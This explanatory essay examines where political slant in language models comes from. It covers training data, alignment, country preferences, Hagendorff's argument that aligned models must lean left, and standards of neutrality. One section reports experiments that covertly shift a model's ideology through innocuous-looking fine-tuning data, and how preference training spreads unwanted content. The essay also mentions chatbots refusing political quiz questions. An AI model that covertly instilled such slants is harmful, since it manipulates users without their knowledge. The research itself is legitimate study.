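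Each layer of a language model represents input text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. In earlier work, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to train a simple classifier to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones by the aligned model's hidden states. The classifier learned a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state. Together the weights form a partisan direction, and a text's position along it is its partisan score, which is positive for Republican-sounding text and negative for Democratic-sounding text. Given one tweet from each party, the classifier scored the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time.

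Tam then gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences and recorded their partisan scores. Some sentences were about politics, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and others were about science, history or everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, with a standard deviation of 0.235. After alignment training, the scores ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

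Alignment training also changed the text on political topics, though the base and aligned models gave similar advice about steak. The base model often wrote in a partisan voice, and not always a left-wing one. It wrote that abortion access was "a right, not a privilege" but predicted that Medicare for All, a plan for government health insurance, would be a disaster. It completed sentences about the American Civil Liberties Union, a liberal-leaning campaign group, and the conservative Heritage Foundation as though each group were speaking. The aligned model described both organisations from the outside and summarised arguments for and against abortion access.

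None of the three hypotheses predicts this result, because all three are explanations for why aligned models lean left. Alignment training seems to have made Llama 3.1 8B tend toward balance instead.

Tam found the partisan direction in the aligned model, so it could still distinguish the parties. She also split the hidden states into 32,768 features, which are recurring patterns that each respond to a certain kind of text. Five of them clearly responded to political content, such as attacks on Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. These were occasionally active in the base model, but none was active in the aligned model on any of the 84 sentences. From this and further experiments, Tam concluded that alignment training had disconnected the partisan structure from the model's writing without removing it. She calls the neutrality a mask because it might slip, for example if a model infers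 a user's politics during a long conversation and starts writing to match.

The aligned model's scores averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although its text was not right-wing. Tam traced about two-thirds of that average to a constant that reflected the congressional tweets. Tam traced most of the remaining explained portion to a formal style with numbered points, which was more common in the Republicans' tweets. An internal score can therefore look partisan for reasons unrelated to policy.

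Tam thinks earlier studies found a left lean because forced-choice tests don't allow the balanced answers a model would otherwise give. This could explain why her results differ from Political Compass scores. It cannot explain the left slant that both Republicans and Democrats saw in free-form answers, or the one-sided answers that GPT-5.5 still gave without the Washington Post's instructions. Those results came from other companies' models, so Llama 3.1 8B could be balanced while GPT-5.5 is not.

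Tam studied one small model from 2024, which Meta had aligned with DPO. She learned the partisan direction on the aligned version, and warns that the base model's scores along it may not measure partisanship. The fall in standard deviation from 0.235 to 0.07 therefore does not directly measure how much partisanship alignment training removed. The Heritage Foundation sentence alone accounts for more than a quarter of the base model's variance, although the standard deviation would still be about 0.20 without it. The change of task could also explain some of the fall, since the aligned model was answering a message while the base model was continuing a sentence.

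The change in the text is more convincing than the change in the scores, and there is similar evidence from other models. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark built from politicians' social media posts, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The share of neutral responses rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Google's Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Most responses still weren't neutral, so a model that has become more balanced can still be slanted. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the bias on a few, such as one about stay-at-home parenting.

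### What the training data contains

Testing the source-text hypothesis directly requires access to the training data, which most companies keep secret. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined three models with public data, including alignment training data for one of them, OLMo 3. They used other language models to classify sampled documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The table shows the results for OLMo 3.

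| Training data | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source text | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Later, more filtered source text | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| Sample answers | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Preference comparisons | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

Political documents were a small share of the data at every stage and a smaller share in alignment training, but the split between left and right was much more uneven there. Ceron and colleagues chose the three models because their data did not overlap, yet the source text of the other two, Falcon 2 and Pythia, also contained more than twice as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. A skew shared across web text would help explain why models from rival companies lean the same way.

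Ceron and colleagues then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting quizzes, grouped into eight policy areas. The OLMo 3 base model already took the same side as its aligned versions, for example favouring a larger welfare state and opposing restrictive migration policy, although its stance was not statistically significant in two areas. Across the areas, the base model's stances correlated at about 0.9 with those in its source text. After training on sample answers, the model's stances correlated at 0.96 with those in the sample answers.

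These results best fit an interaction, because the base model already had the lean and the alignment data pushed in the same direction. But the correlations cannot show which data the model's stances came from. All the datasets favoured the same side in each policy area, so a model that had learned only from the source text would also have matched the sample answers. Each correlation also uses only eight points. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which studied opinions on US Supreme Court cases, found no significant correlation between models' leanings and the data used after the first stage of training.

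Any slant in the classifier probably did not create the skew toward left-leaning documents. When Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on documents that people had labelled, it missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than the measured one. A separate count of the news websites in the source text, made without the classifier, also found more left-leaning material.

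### Preferences between countries

The clearest evidence that alignment training causes slant concerns a different kind of slant, favouring some countries over others. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested for this by comparing the base and aligned versions of seven models from seven developers, three Western and four Chinese.

In one of Bladon and Bent's scenarios, a country shoots down a military aircraft in its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and the order of the answers, and based their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models' answers to the two questions were reasonably consistent.

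The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China. After alignment training, it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The exception, 01.AI's Yi, moved slightly against China. With only seven models, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight.

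Only one of the four Chinese models, Qwen, clearly favoured China after alignment training. Baichuan and GLM ended close to neutral, although GLM's base version had been strongly unfavourable to China. Bladon and Bent suspect that this supposed base version had already had some instruction training.

Qwen's preference for China does not seem to depend on facts about the country. When Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest. Instructing Qwen to be as neutral as possible weakened its preference for China but did not remove it.

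However, the preference was far weaker when Qwen could first explain its reasoning in a sentence or two, which is a more natural format. It then picked China only slightly more often than the other country. The forced choice may have revealed a preference that ordinary users would rarely notice.

Bladon and Bent acknowledge that alignment training may have made an existing preference detectable rather than created one. That explanation is less likely for Qwen than for some of the other models, because Qwen's base version chose one of the two permitted answers almost every time. The base version of Mistral's model almost never did, so its neutral score is little evidence that it was neutral. All seven models are small, and the scenarios left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and other subjects where Chinese developers have the most reason to intervene. Bladon and Bent also cannot tell a deliberate preference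 from a side effect of training for helpfulness or caution.

### How harmless-looking data can create a slant

Two experiments from 2026 show how such side effects could occur. In both, researchers deliberately created the conditions for a slant, so the results don't show whether companies' training has produced one.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers, each about a single subject. One set contained 200 economics questions with answers that emphasised free markets, and another gave left-leaning answers to the same questions. The answers were factually defensible, written in dry academic prose and free of party names, and all the sets passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

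The models' views changed on subjects the training had not mentioned, such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, training on right-leaning economics moved them an average of 0.186 to the right, and training on left-leaning economics moved them an average of 0.168 to the left. Training on answers about musical taste had a similar effect, with country music shifting views in one direction and pop, indie and hip-hop in the other. Even 50 examples of workplace advice, which tended to explain individual complaints in terms of wider systems, moved the model 0.152 to the left.

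Graham and colleagues call this ideological generalisation. They suggest that the model infers what kind of person would write the answers and then takes on that person's other views. If so, the slant comes from an interaction between the source text, which taught the model which opinions tend to go together, and a little further training on one opinion, which brings out the rest. A company could therefore create a political slant by training a chatbot on its own personnel guidance, without anybody mentioning politics.

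Putting examples from the training data in the prompt, without training the model on them, gives an indication of what effect training would have. On economics questions, five examples had nearly as much effect as the full training. On other subjects, the examples usually had an effect in the same direction as training, but a smaller one.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the measure. Google's Gemma 3 moved only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On a separate set of survey questions, GPT-4.1's partisan score changed by a few hundredths. Adding an equal amount of ordinary training data roughly halved the left-wing shift and removed most of the right-wing one. Companies' own alignment training is also far more varied than 200 economics questions.

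Some of the change may also reflect weaker safeguards rather than ideology. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave more extreme answers both to questions designed to draw out hard-right views and to those designed to draw out hard-left views. Its extremity score on the hard-left questions rose from 0.11 to 0.31, which a purely right-wing outlook would not explain.

Raters can also strengthen a slant they don't share. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a version of Qwen 2.5 so that, on certain prompts, its good answers included the word "AI", relevant or not, while its poor answers left it out. GPT-4.1, used in place of human raters, chose the better answers and so usually chose the ones containing "AI". Preference training then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%.

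When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. The word still spread because a comparison records which answer a rater chose but not why. Hahm and colleagues found a similar effect with sexist, populist and militarist messages when a reward model picked the best of several answers. The unwanted content increased even when the answers containing it were only slightly better, but not when the two kinds of answer were about equally good.

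Political slant could grow in the same way. A base model trained mostly on articles in favour of a carbon tax may argue for the tax more skilfully than against it. Raters who judge only the quality of the writing would then reward the left-leaning answer. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether this happens in ordinary training, though they cite evidence that reward models trained to prefer truthful answers can lean politically.

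### Which explanation fits which models

The best-supported explanation for left-right slant is an interaction between pretraining and alignment training, and OLMo 3 is the clearest case. Its base model already leaned left, and its alignment data was more lopsided than its source text. Rozado later found a very mild lean in base models, which also supports this explanation. Experiments by Graham and colleagues and by Hahm and colleagues make it more plausible because they show two ways further training can build on what a model already contains. But nobody has yet retrained OLMo 3 after changing only the political balance of its alignment data, so how much each stage contributes is unknown.

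Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, because its alignment training mainly produced balance. Alignment training is the most likely source of Qwen 2.5's preference for China. That finding may not apply to left-right slant, since a developer may handle foreign affairs and taxation very differently.

The leading commercial chatbots are the hardest to judge because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release their base models for comparison. Some indirect evidence suggests that the source text does not fully explain their slant. In the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5 usually gave only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always presented both sides. Yet the public collections of source text that Ceron and colleagues studied, which came from different developers, had very similar political stances. If OpenAI's and Google's collections are also similar, most of the gap between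 their chatbots must come from later choices, such as how each company trains its model to handle a controversial question in a short answer.

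## The argument that a harmless and honest model must lean left

A company that finds a left lean in its chatbot might try to train the lean away. In July 2025, Hagendorff argued that no company can do this without making the chatbot less harmless or less honest. A model trained to be both, he wrote, "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Alignment training aims to make models harmless and honest.
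2. Harmlessness matches the main moral concerns of the left, which are care and fairness.
3. Honesty means following the evidence and expert consensus, which people on the right reject more often.
4. Developers do not train models to value loyalty, authority or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives.
5. An aligned model must therefore lean left.

Hagendorff also claims that researchers who treat the lean as a problem are arguing against alignment itself. This could be false even if the lean is unavoidable.

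Hagendorff is right that alignment training aims for harmlessness and honesty, but his conclusion leaves out helpfulness. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose their models' values, found that every project it examined also aimed for helpfulness. A helpful model writes a good speech for a conservative who asks for one, so helpfulness works against a tendency to serve only one side.

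### Moral foundations in people and models

The supposed match between harmlessness and the left comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with colleagues. According to the theory, moral judgements rest on five basic intuitions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Later work added liberty. In Haidt and Graham's research, liberals gave most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weighted the original five about equally.

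Some evidence suggests that language models share the liberal pattern. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models from six companies 116 short scenes and asked how wrong the behaviour was, from 0 to 4. The scenes included a teenage boy laughing at an amputee on the subway (a violation of care) and an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year (a violation of loyalty). On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than a national sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. For most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

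However, models that were stricter about care also tended to be stricter about authority and sanctity. If training for harmlessness displaced conservative concerns, those models would be more likely to be lenient about authority and sanctity. Kirgis suspects that all the companies want to avoid toxic output, which would make a model stricter about many kinds of offence.

Loyalty, where models differed most from people, fits Hagendorff's argument better. Loyalty often conflicts with honesty. For example, the employee who jokes about his company may be telling the truth. Kirgis suggests that training for honesty could therefore make models more lenient about disloyalty, but he did not test this.

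In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) asked seven chatbots to rank the five original moral foundations by importance. All seven put care first and fairness second. The paper's title is Haidt's reply when the researchers emailed him the results. They then gave the same chatbots 12 measures of political ideology. ChatGPT and Perplexity leaned furthest left, but Gemini had no measurable lean, although it had ranked care and fairness just as highly. A model can apparently put care and fairness first without taking left-wing positions.

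This is only suggestive, because how a chatbot describes its values is a poor guide to how it behaves. Neuman and colleagues also measured the lean against each chatbot's own estimate of how a typical American would answer, though they report that using the scales' midpoints instead would have made little difference.

### Whose harm counts

Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues challenge moral foundations theory in *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*. They argue that liberals and conservatives share one morality, based on harm, but disagree about who is vulnerable to it. The later journal version, *Liberals and conservatives see different victims*, reports 12 studies, with more than 6,000 participants according to Manne (2026), in *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views*. Liberals saw immigrants, racial minorities and the environment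 as much more vulnerable than chief executives or churches, while conservatives saw them all as about equally vulnerable. In experiments, changing people's assumptions about vulnerability also changed their moral judgements.

Womick and colleagues also think the standard questionnaire makes conservatives appear to have more moral concerns. Its questions about authority and purity concern obedience to church leaders and sexual chastity, but other research has found that liberals care more than conservatives about obeying environmentalists and about the purity of nature. In the questionnaire's data, loyalty and authority correlate at 0.88, which is hard to reconcile with treating them as separate foundations.

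If this criticism is right, training a model to avoid harm does not by itself favour the left. On abortion, someone who counts the fetus as a victim could want a harmless model to discourage the procedure, while someone who thinks first of the pregnant woman could want it to help her find a clinic. On policing, the victim might be a man shot by an officer, an officer shot by a suspect, or a shopkeeper whose street the police no longer patrol. A strict border policy harms the migrants it turns away, but its supporters would say a lax one harms citizens who compete with newcomers for housing.

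Developers have to decide which of these harms their models should try to prevent. Hagendorff describes their rules as aimed at hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which often involve harm to groups. This is close to how liberals think about vulnerability, so a left lean could come from whom developers choose to protect. GPT-5.5 wrote a blanket attack on Christianity but refused to write one on Islam, which fits this explanation. A developer could protect Christians and Muslims equally and still be training for harmlessness.

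Hagendorff could reply that some groups really are more vulnerable than others. That may well be true, but he would have to argue for it case by case, because the meaning of "harmless" does not establish it. The psychological evidence is also limited, since all the participants in the preprint's studies lived in the United States and most of the samples were not nationally representative.

### The evidence about left-wing people and governments

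Hagendorff supports his argument with research that he thinks shows left-wing people and governments do better by ethical standards that emphasise harm. He cites studies that found liberals more open to new ideas and more reflective, and conservatives more manipulative and more rigid in their thinking. He also cites research which found that left-wing governments spend less on the military and reduce inequality, and that conflict becomes more likely when a country's leadership moves from left to right.

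This evidence is selective. Hagendorff does not discuss economic growth, crime or the record of communist governments, and a conservative would probably want all three included. Some of his findings, such as those on carbon emissions and life expectancy, come from the United States. He acknowledges that there are no universal patterns, but his choice of measures determines much of the result. For example, he counts low military spending as a benefit, while a supporter of deterrence would say that a strong army prevents wars.

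The evidence also does little to support his conclusion about models. Even if liberals are more reflective on average, it doesn't follow that a model trained to avoid harm will favour their tax policy.

### Whether truth can be politically biased

Hagendorff's argument about honesty is most convincing where experts agree and one political side rejects their conclusions. His examples are climate change and the effectiveness of vaccines, which people on the far right are more likely to deny. A model that says vaccines work is accurate, and the answer isn't biased just because one side dislikes it. A model that took a position halfway between the two sides would be less honest.

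But experts also reject some positions that are popular on the left. When the University of Chicago's IGM Forum polled leading American economists in 2012, most disagreed that rent control had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that food from genetically engineered crops was less safe than other food. Green parties in Europe had campaigned against these crops for years. An honest model would look right-wing on a test of such questions.

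Hagendorff may still be right that people on the right reject expert consensus more often overall. If so, honest models would lean left on average across factual disputes, by an amount that depends on which disputes a test includes. But that would not determine how the models should answer policy questions. For example, a model can say that humans are warming the planet without recommending a carbon tax over nuclear power or adaptation.

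A truthful answer can still be slanted by what it leaves out. An answer about rent control might mention only the tenants who can afford to stay in their homes, or only the landlords who stop renting out flats. Accuracy on a disputed fact is not a political slant, but training a model never to state a falsehood would not prevent it from choosing facts that favour one side.

### An experiment that trained models on the truth

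The main experimental evidence connecting honesty with a left lean comes from *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), which tested reward models, the models that score answers during RLHF. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each pair on the same topic. In one pair, which MIT News' *Study* quotes, the left-leaning statement was that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning one was that employers should decide.

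Three existing reward models, trained on human preferences, all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The largest had the strongest lean, though the models also differed in training data and methods.

Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They started from Pythia base models in three sizes and used four datasets: questions that invite common misconceptions, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that other AI models had written, such as the false claim that the Danube is the longest river in Africa. Although this material had almost nothing to do with politics, the reward models gave higher scores to left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. Larger models usually leaned further left. Jad Kabbara, who led the project with Suyash Fulay, told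 MIT News that the team was "quite surprised".

The researchers checked two possible explanations for the lean. The first was political material in the datasets, but a keyword search found it in only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and they removed it before training. The second was wording, for example if false statements and right-leaning ones both used the word "not" more often. To test this, they trained a very simple program that looked only at short sequences of words. It showed the same lean on the AI-written facts, so style may explain the results for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its results were not clearly related to those of the reward models. Even without the AI-written facts, at least eight of the remaining nine combinations leaned left.

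The lean varied widely by topic. Fulay and colleagues report an overall coefficient and an adjustment for each topic, and the table shows their sum. Negative numbers mean left-leaning statements got higher scores. The two kinds of model may score on different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
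|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

Hagendorff cites this study and suggests that truthful models lean left because they accept the scientific consensus on subjects like climate and public health. The table gives little support to that explanation. If it were right, the models trained on true and false statements should have leaned furthest left on climate change, but they leaned more than three times as far left on labour unions. Experts can study how unions affect wages, but people's views of unions depend heavily on values.

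The source text that base models learn from may explain the left lean better than truthfulness does. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the source text they examined, and training on facts might have brought out associations the base models had picked up from such text. Fulay and colleagues did not determine the cause, or whether training for truth produces more or less slant than training for other goals. Without that comparison, their experiment cannot show that truthfulness was responsible.

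The Pythia models are small and old, and nobody seems to have repeated the truth training on current ones. A later study of reward models trained on human preferences, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), found a different pattern. It compared the scores that seven reward models gave to answers in Pew surveys with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. The scores best matched the opinions of Southerners with less formal education, and matched those of people with more extreme political views relatively poorly. At least one of the seven models, UltraRM, was one of the three that favoured left-leaning statements in 2024. The methods probably explain much of the difference. Elle measured how closely a model's scores matched the spread of opinion in a group, so a model that scored several answers about equally would resemble a group with mixed opinions.

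Later evidence on model size is also mixed. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found a stronger left lean in larger models. But *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), which studied news summaries, found that small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 leaned left while the largest moved towards the centre-right. If honesty made models lean left, and larger models were better at telling truth from falsehood, the lean should grow more consistently with size.

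### Aligned models that do not lean left

Hagendorff says that aligned models *must* lean left, so a single aligned model that does not would refute him. Several models come close to doing so. Tam found that alignment training moved Llama 3.1 8B towards balance, and Barmettler's models were centrist on Swiss referendums. *When Bigger Isn't Better* gave models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles to summarise, and about 63% to 66% of what two versions of Google's Gemma 3 wrote was right-leaning. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* found that models gave more centrist or right-leaning answers to questions in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian than to questions in English.

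Companies with similar stated aims have also produced chatbots that handle political questions very differently. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) studied how models respond to requests for advice. On public policy, Muse and Anthropic's Sonnet reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. GPT, Qwen and Ministral mostly went along with the user's position, while Grok was more likely to push its own. The study ruled out differences in ability as the cause and attributed the contrast to how each company trained its model.

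A defender of Hagendorff could object, with some justification, that a balanced answer may only hide a political lean. *Advising or Convincing?* notes that its results show what a model does with a position, not whether it has one. Brookings also reported that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions from two political quizzes, and a refusal reveals no opinion either way. But if a model consistently gives users balanced answers, any hidden preference matters much less to them, and Hagendorff's argument is about the bias that models exhibit.

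The defender could also say that a model that leans right, or doesn't lean at all, is not properly aligned. That would make the conclusion true by definition, so no experiment could test it.

### When another government defines harm

Hagendorff writes that harmlessness may reflect a consensus about human rights and dignity in liberal democracies. Other governments define harm differently. China's rules for AI services treat damage to the nation's image and to social stability as harms. A Chinese company could describe its model's refusal to help organise a petition as harmless behaviour. The company would then be training the model to respect authority and be loyal to the state, which are values Hagendorff claims developers leave out. That claim is therefore about Western companies.

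Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, assume that alignment techniques can serve very different values. They write that developers could now train an AI to share the outlook of a "national-conservative culture warrior" or a "single-party state cadre", though they don't want anyone to do so. They think every model should be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and that developers may vary its values only within those limits. They don't require harmlessness, which avoids some of the dispute about victims. But what counts as lawful also depends on the government, since a model that obeyed Chinese law would have to censor.

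A government's definition of harm does not necessarily change all of a model's views. In Barmettler's study of 66 models, a model's country of origin did not predict its position on the Swiss questionnaire, and Chinese models, like the others, were to the left of the average member of parliament. Chinese rules seem to affect answers about the Chinese state much more than those about a Swiss minimum wage. Results for other regions are more varied. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes research in which models from Arabic-speaking countries often favoured public figures associated with free markets, but differed from Western models on social issues.

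### The weaker conclusion that survives

A more modest version of the argument is plausible. If a developer defines harm mainly the way Western companies do and trains its model to follow expert consensus, the model will probably lean left on some subjects unless the developer also trains it to be balanced. This is likely on climate change and discrimination, but much less likely on taxation and the death penalty.

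Recent evidence fits this version. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) recorded which argument models gave first when they answered political questions. Every model opened more often with a left-wing or socially libertarian argument, though the lean was fairly small. On average, 57.3% of answers on economic questions opened with a left-wing argument, and 62.5% of those on social questions opened with a libertarian one, where an even split would be 50%. Models were also more likely to dismiss the argument they opened with when it came from the other side. On social questions, they dismissed 9.6% of authoritarian openings and 2.0% of libertarian ones.

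The lean could also come from training models to avoid controversy, rather than from harmlessness or honesty. Luca Rettenberger found that models agreed most with left-wing parties on a German voting quiz. According to Communications of the ACM, he expected this result because companies usually train models to be uncontroversial, and right-wing views are often more contentious. If he is right, the same training could produce a right-wing lean in a country where left-wing views are more contentious.

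### Whether critics of the lean oppose alignment

Hagendorff argues that critics who call the lean a bias treat neutrality as the ideal, and that real neutrality would mean indifference to harm. He adds that efforts to reduce the lean give "morally regressive positions" undeserved legitimacy. There seems to be no published reply that addresses his argument directly.

This misdescribes many critics. Someone who objects when GPT-5.5 gives only the arguments against the death penalty doesn't necessarily want it to deny climate change or explain how to build a bomb. Even Askell and colleagues called the aims of alignment partly subjective, and a critic who says a company has defined harm too narrowly is helping to define those aims.

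Neuman and colleagues defend the lean more cautiously. They think researchers should reserve the word "bias" for prejudice and distorted judgement, and not apply it to a model that merely gives some principles more weight than others. The distinction is useful, but a chatbot that always gives more weight to one side's principles could still influence many people.

Neuman and colleagues are less convincing when they compare the models to people behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. Neuman and colleagues suggest that language models may have a similar viewpoint because the models have no personal identity or interests to protect. But the researchers also attribute the models' left lean to text by urban, educated Westerners, guidelines from Western organisations and companies'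 fear of a backlash. Those influences come from particular people and organisations with interests of their own, so the models do not have the viewpoint Rawls described.

Hagendorff is right that a model should not be neutral about everything. But a developer can want balance on a political question without being indifferent to violence. A model could explain the arguments for and against legal abortion fairly and still refuse to help anyone threaten a clinic's staff or burn down a church.

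## What political neutrality could mean for a model

A developer that wants a politically neutral model has to decide what neutrality requires. Researchers can measure slant against a reference point, such as the average voter or the midpoint between the parties, but this doesn't explain why a model should aim for that point. Political philosophers have worked for decades on the similar problem of what it would mean for a government to be neutral between its citizens' beliefs.

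### Neutrality of aim, justification and effect

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A state is neutral in aim if it does nothing intended to favour one outlook on life over another, and neutral in effect if its actions don't make any outlook more or less popular. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible in practice, because any set of laws makes some ways of life easier than others.

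Charles Larmore, in *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), was more concerned with a government's reasons for its decisions than with their effects. Neutrality of justification requires that a government can defend its decisions without assuming that one outlook is better than another. Joseph Raz, who criticised the ideal of a neutral state in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), understood neutrality as helping or hindering each side to the same degree, which is closer to neutrality of effect.

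Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the arguments for and against requiring voters to show photo ID. In the United States, supporters mostly want to prevent fraud, and opponents worry that eligible people without ID will be unable to vote.

An answer about voter ID laws would be neutral in effect only if it helped neither side. Polls have found that about eight in ten Americans favour requiring photo identification to vote, so many readers already know the case for it and will learn more from the case against. Two equally long and equally good lists of arguments could therefore reduce support for the laws. The developer could compensate by lengthening the case in favour, but it would have to predict how each reader would react, and opponents of the laws could fairly complain that it was helping supporters. Refusing to answer also has an effect, because it leaves the majority view unchallenged.

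Neutrality of aim requires only that the developer doesn't train or instruct the model to win people over to either side. Developers can achieve this, but it guarantees very little, because training can produce a slant nobody planned. Outsiders also can't easily check what a developer intended.

Under neutrality of justification, every choice in a model's answer needs a reason that both supporters and opponents could accept. In an answer about voter identification laws, the model could put the arguments in favour first because the user mentioned them first. It should report that people very rarely impersonate other voters at polling stations, which weakens the main argument for the laws. It should also report that Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons found no significant negative effect of strict identification laws on turnout between 2008 and 2018, which weakens the main argument against them.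 Both findings belong in the answer because they are well supported and relevant, and a developer could publish that reason without embarrassment. Supporters of the laws could not accept "readers ought to oppose these laws" as a reason.

This is the most useful of the three standards for a chatbot, because a developer can write down its reasons and others can check whether it applies them to both sides. A chatbot can also meet this standard more easily than a government can, because a legislature must either pass the identification law or not, while a chatbot can explain both positions without choosing one.

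### Why full neutrality may be impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be completely neutral. Some of their reasons are philosophical. Neutrality depends on values such as tolerance, moderate views are also a political position, and taking no action helps whichever side is already stronger. Their other reasons are technical. Source text and human raters introduce biases, and because a model's answers are partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give one user a slanted answer.

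The technical reasons are hard to dispute, but the philosophical ones rule out less than the paper's title suggests. The argument that inaction helps the stronger side is an objection to neutrality of effect, which Rawls had already given up. Moderate views are a position too, but a model can describe two positions without recommending a compromise between them. Fisher and colleagues themselves accept that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who share values such as tolerance.

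They borrow Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies each one to the question about voter identification.

| Technique | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to discuss the laws | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The model lists the states that have such laws but gives no arguments | The question goes unanswered |
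| Reasonable pluralism | The model explains every reasonable view | Answers get long, and somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model argues for one side and labels the answer as one-sided | The answer can still influence readers |
| Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets much the same answer | The model can't give personal advice |
| Reflective neutrality | The answer matches the user's own politics | Users hear less from the other side |
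| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known slants | The slants remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose between chatbots with different slants | Users need to know what the slants are |

Fisher and colleagues judged each technique by whether it is useful, safe, clear and fair, and whether it leaves the user in control. None met all five criteria. Uniform neutrality came closest, failing only on user control. Neutrality through diversity resembles a free press, where readers can buy both left-wing and right-wing newspapers, but it does not work well while most leading chatbots lean the same way.

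### When balance costs accuracy

Reasonable pluralism comes closest of these techniques to what most people mean by a balanced answer. The usual objection is that it can make a weak claim look credible. If a model gave equal space to the claim that millions of people vote illegally in American elections and to the evidence against it, readers could reasonably conclude that experts were divided. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that seeking balance may lead developers to include lower-quality information.

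One experiment shows how a cautious model can overdo balance. Researchers asked several models, now old, for opinions on 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, having decided in advance that a direct answer was best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented a range of views 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7%. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time, yet still presented several views on 99.3% of ordinary political questions. GPT-4o also classified all the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with its classifications only 75% of the time, so its lead over Claude is uncertain.

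Balance also makes more sense for some of these rights than for others. The Declaration bans slavery, and a model that gave both sides of that question would fail its users. But the Declaration also includes a right to paid holidays, which American law does not guarantee and which people can sensibly argue about.

A developer can limit false balance by asking the model for several perspectives only where the evidence or people's moral views are unsettled. On voter identification, the model would state plainly how rare voter impersonation is and give both sides on whether preventing it is worth the inconvenience. People will still disagree about which questions are settled, but that is a narrower dispute than whether a model should be balanced at all.

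### What the companies' rules require

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and be accurate on every topic. Claude should also be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support.

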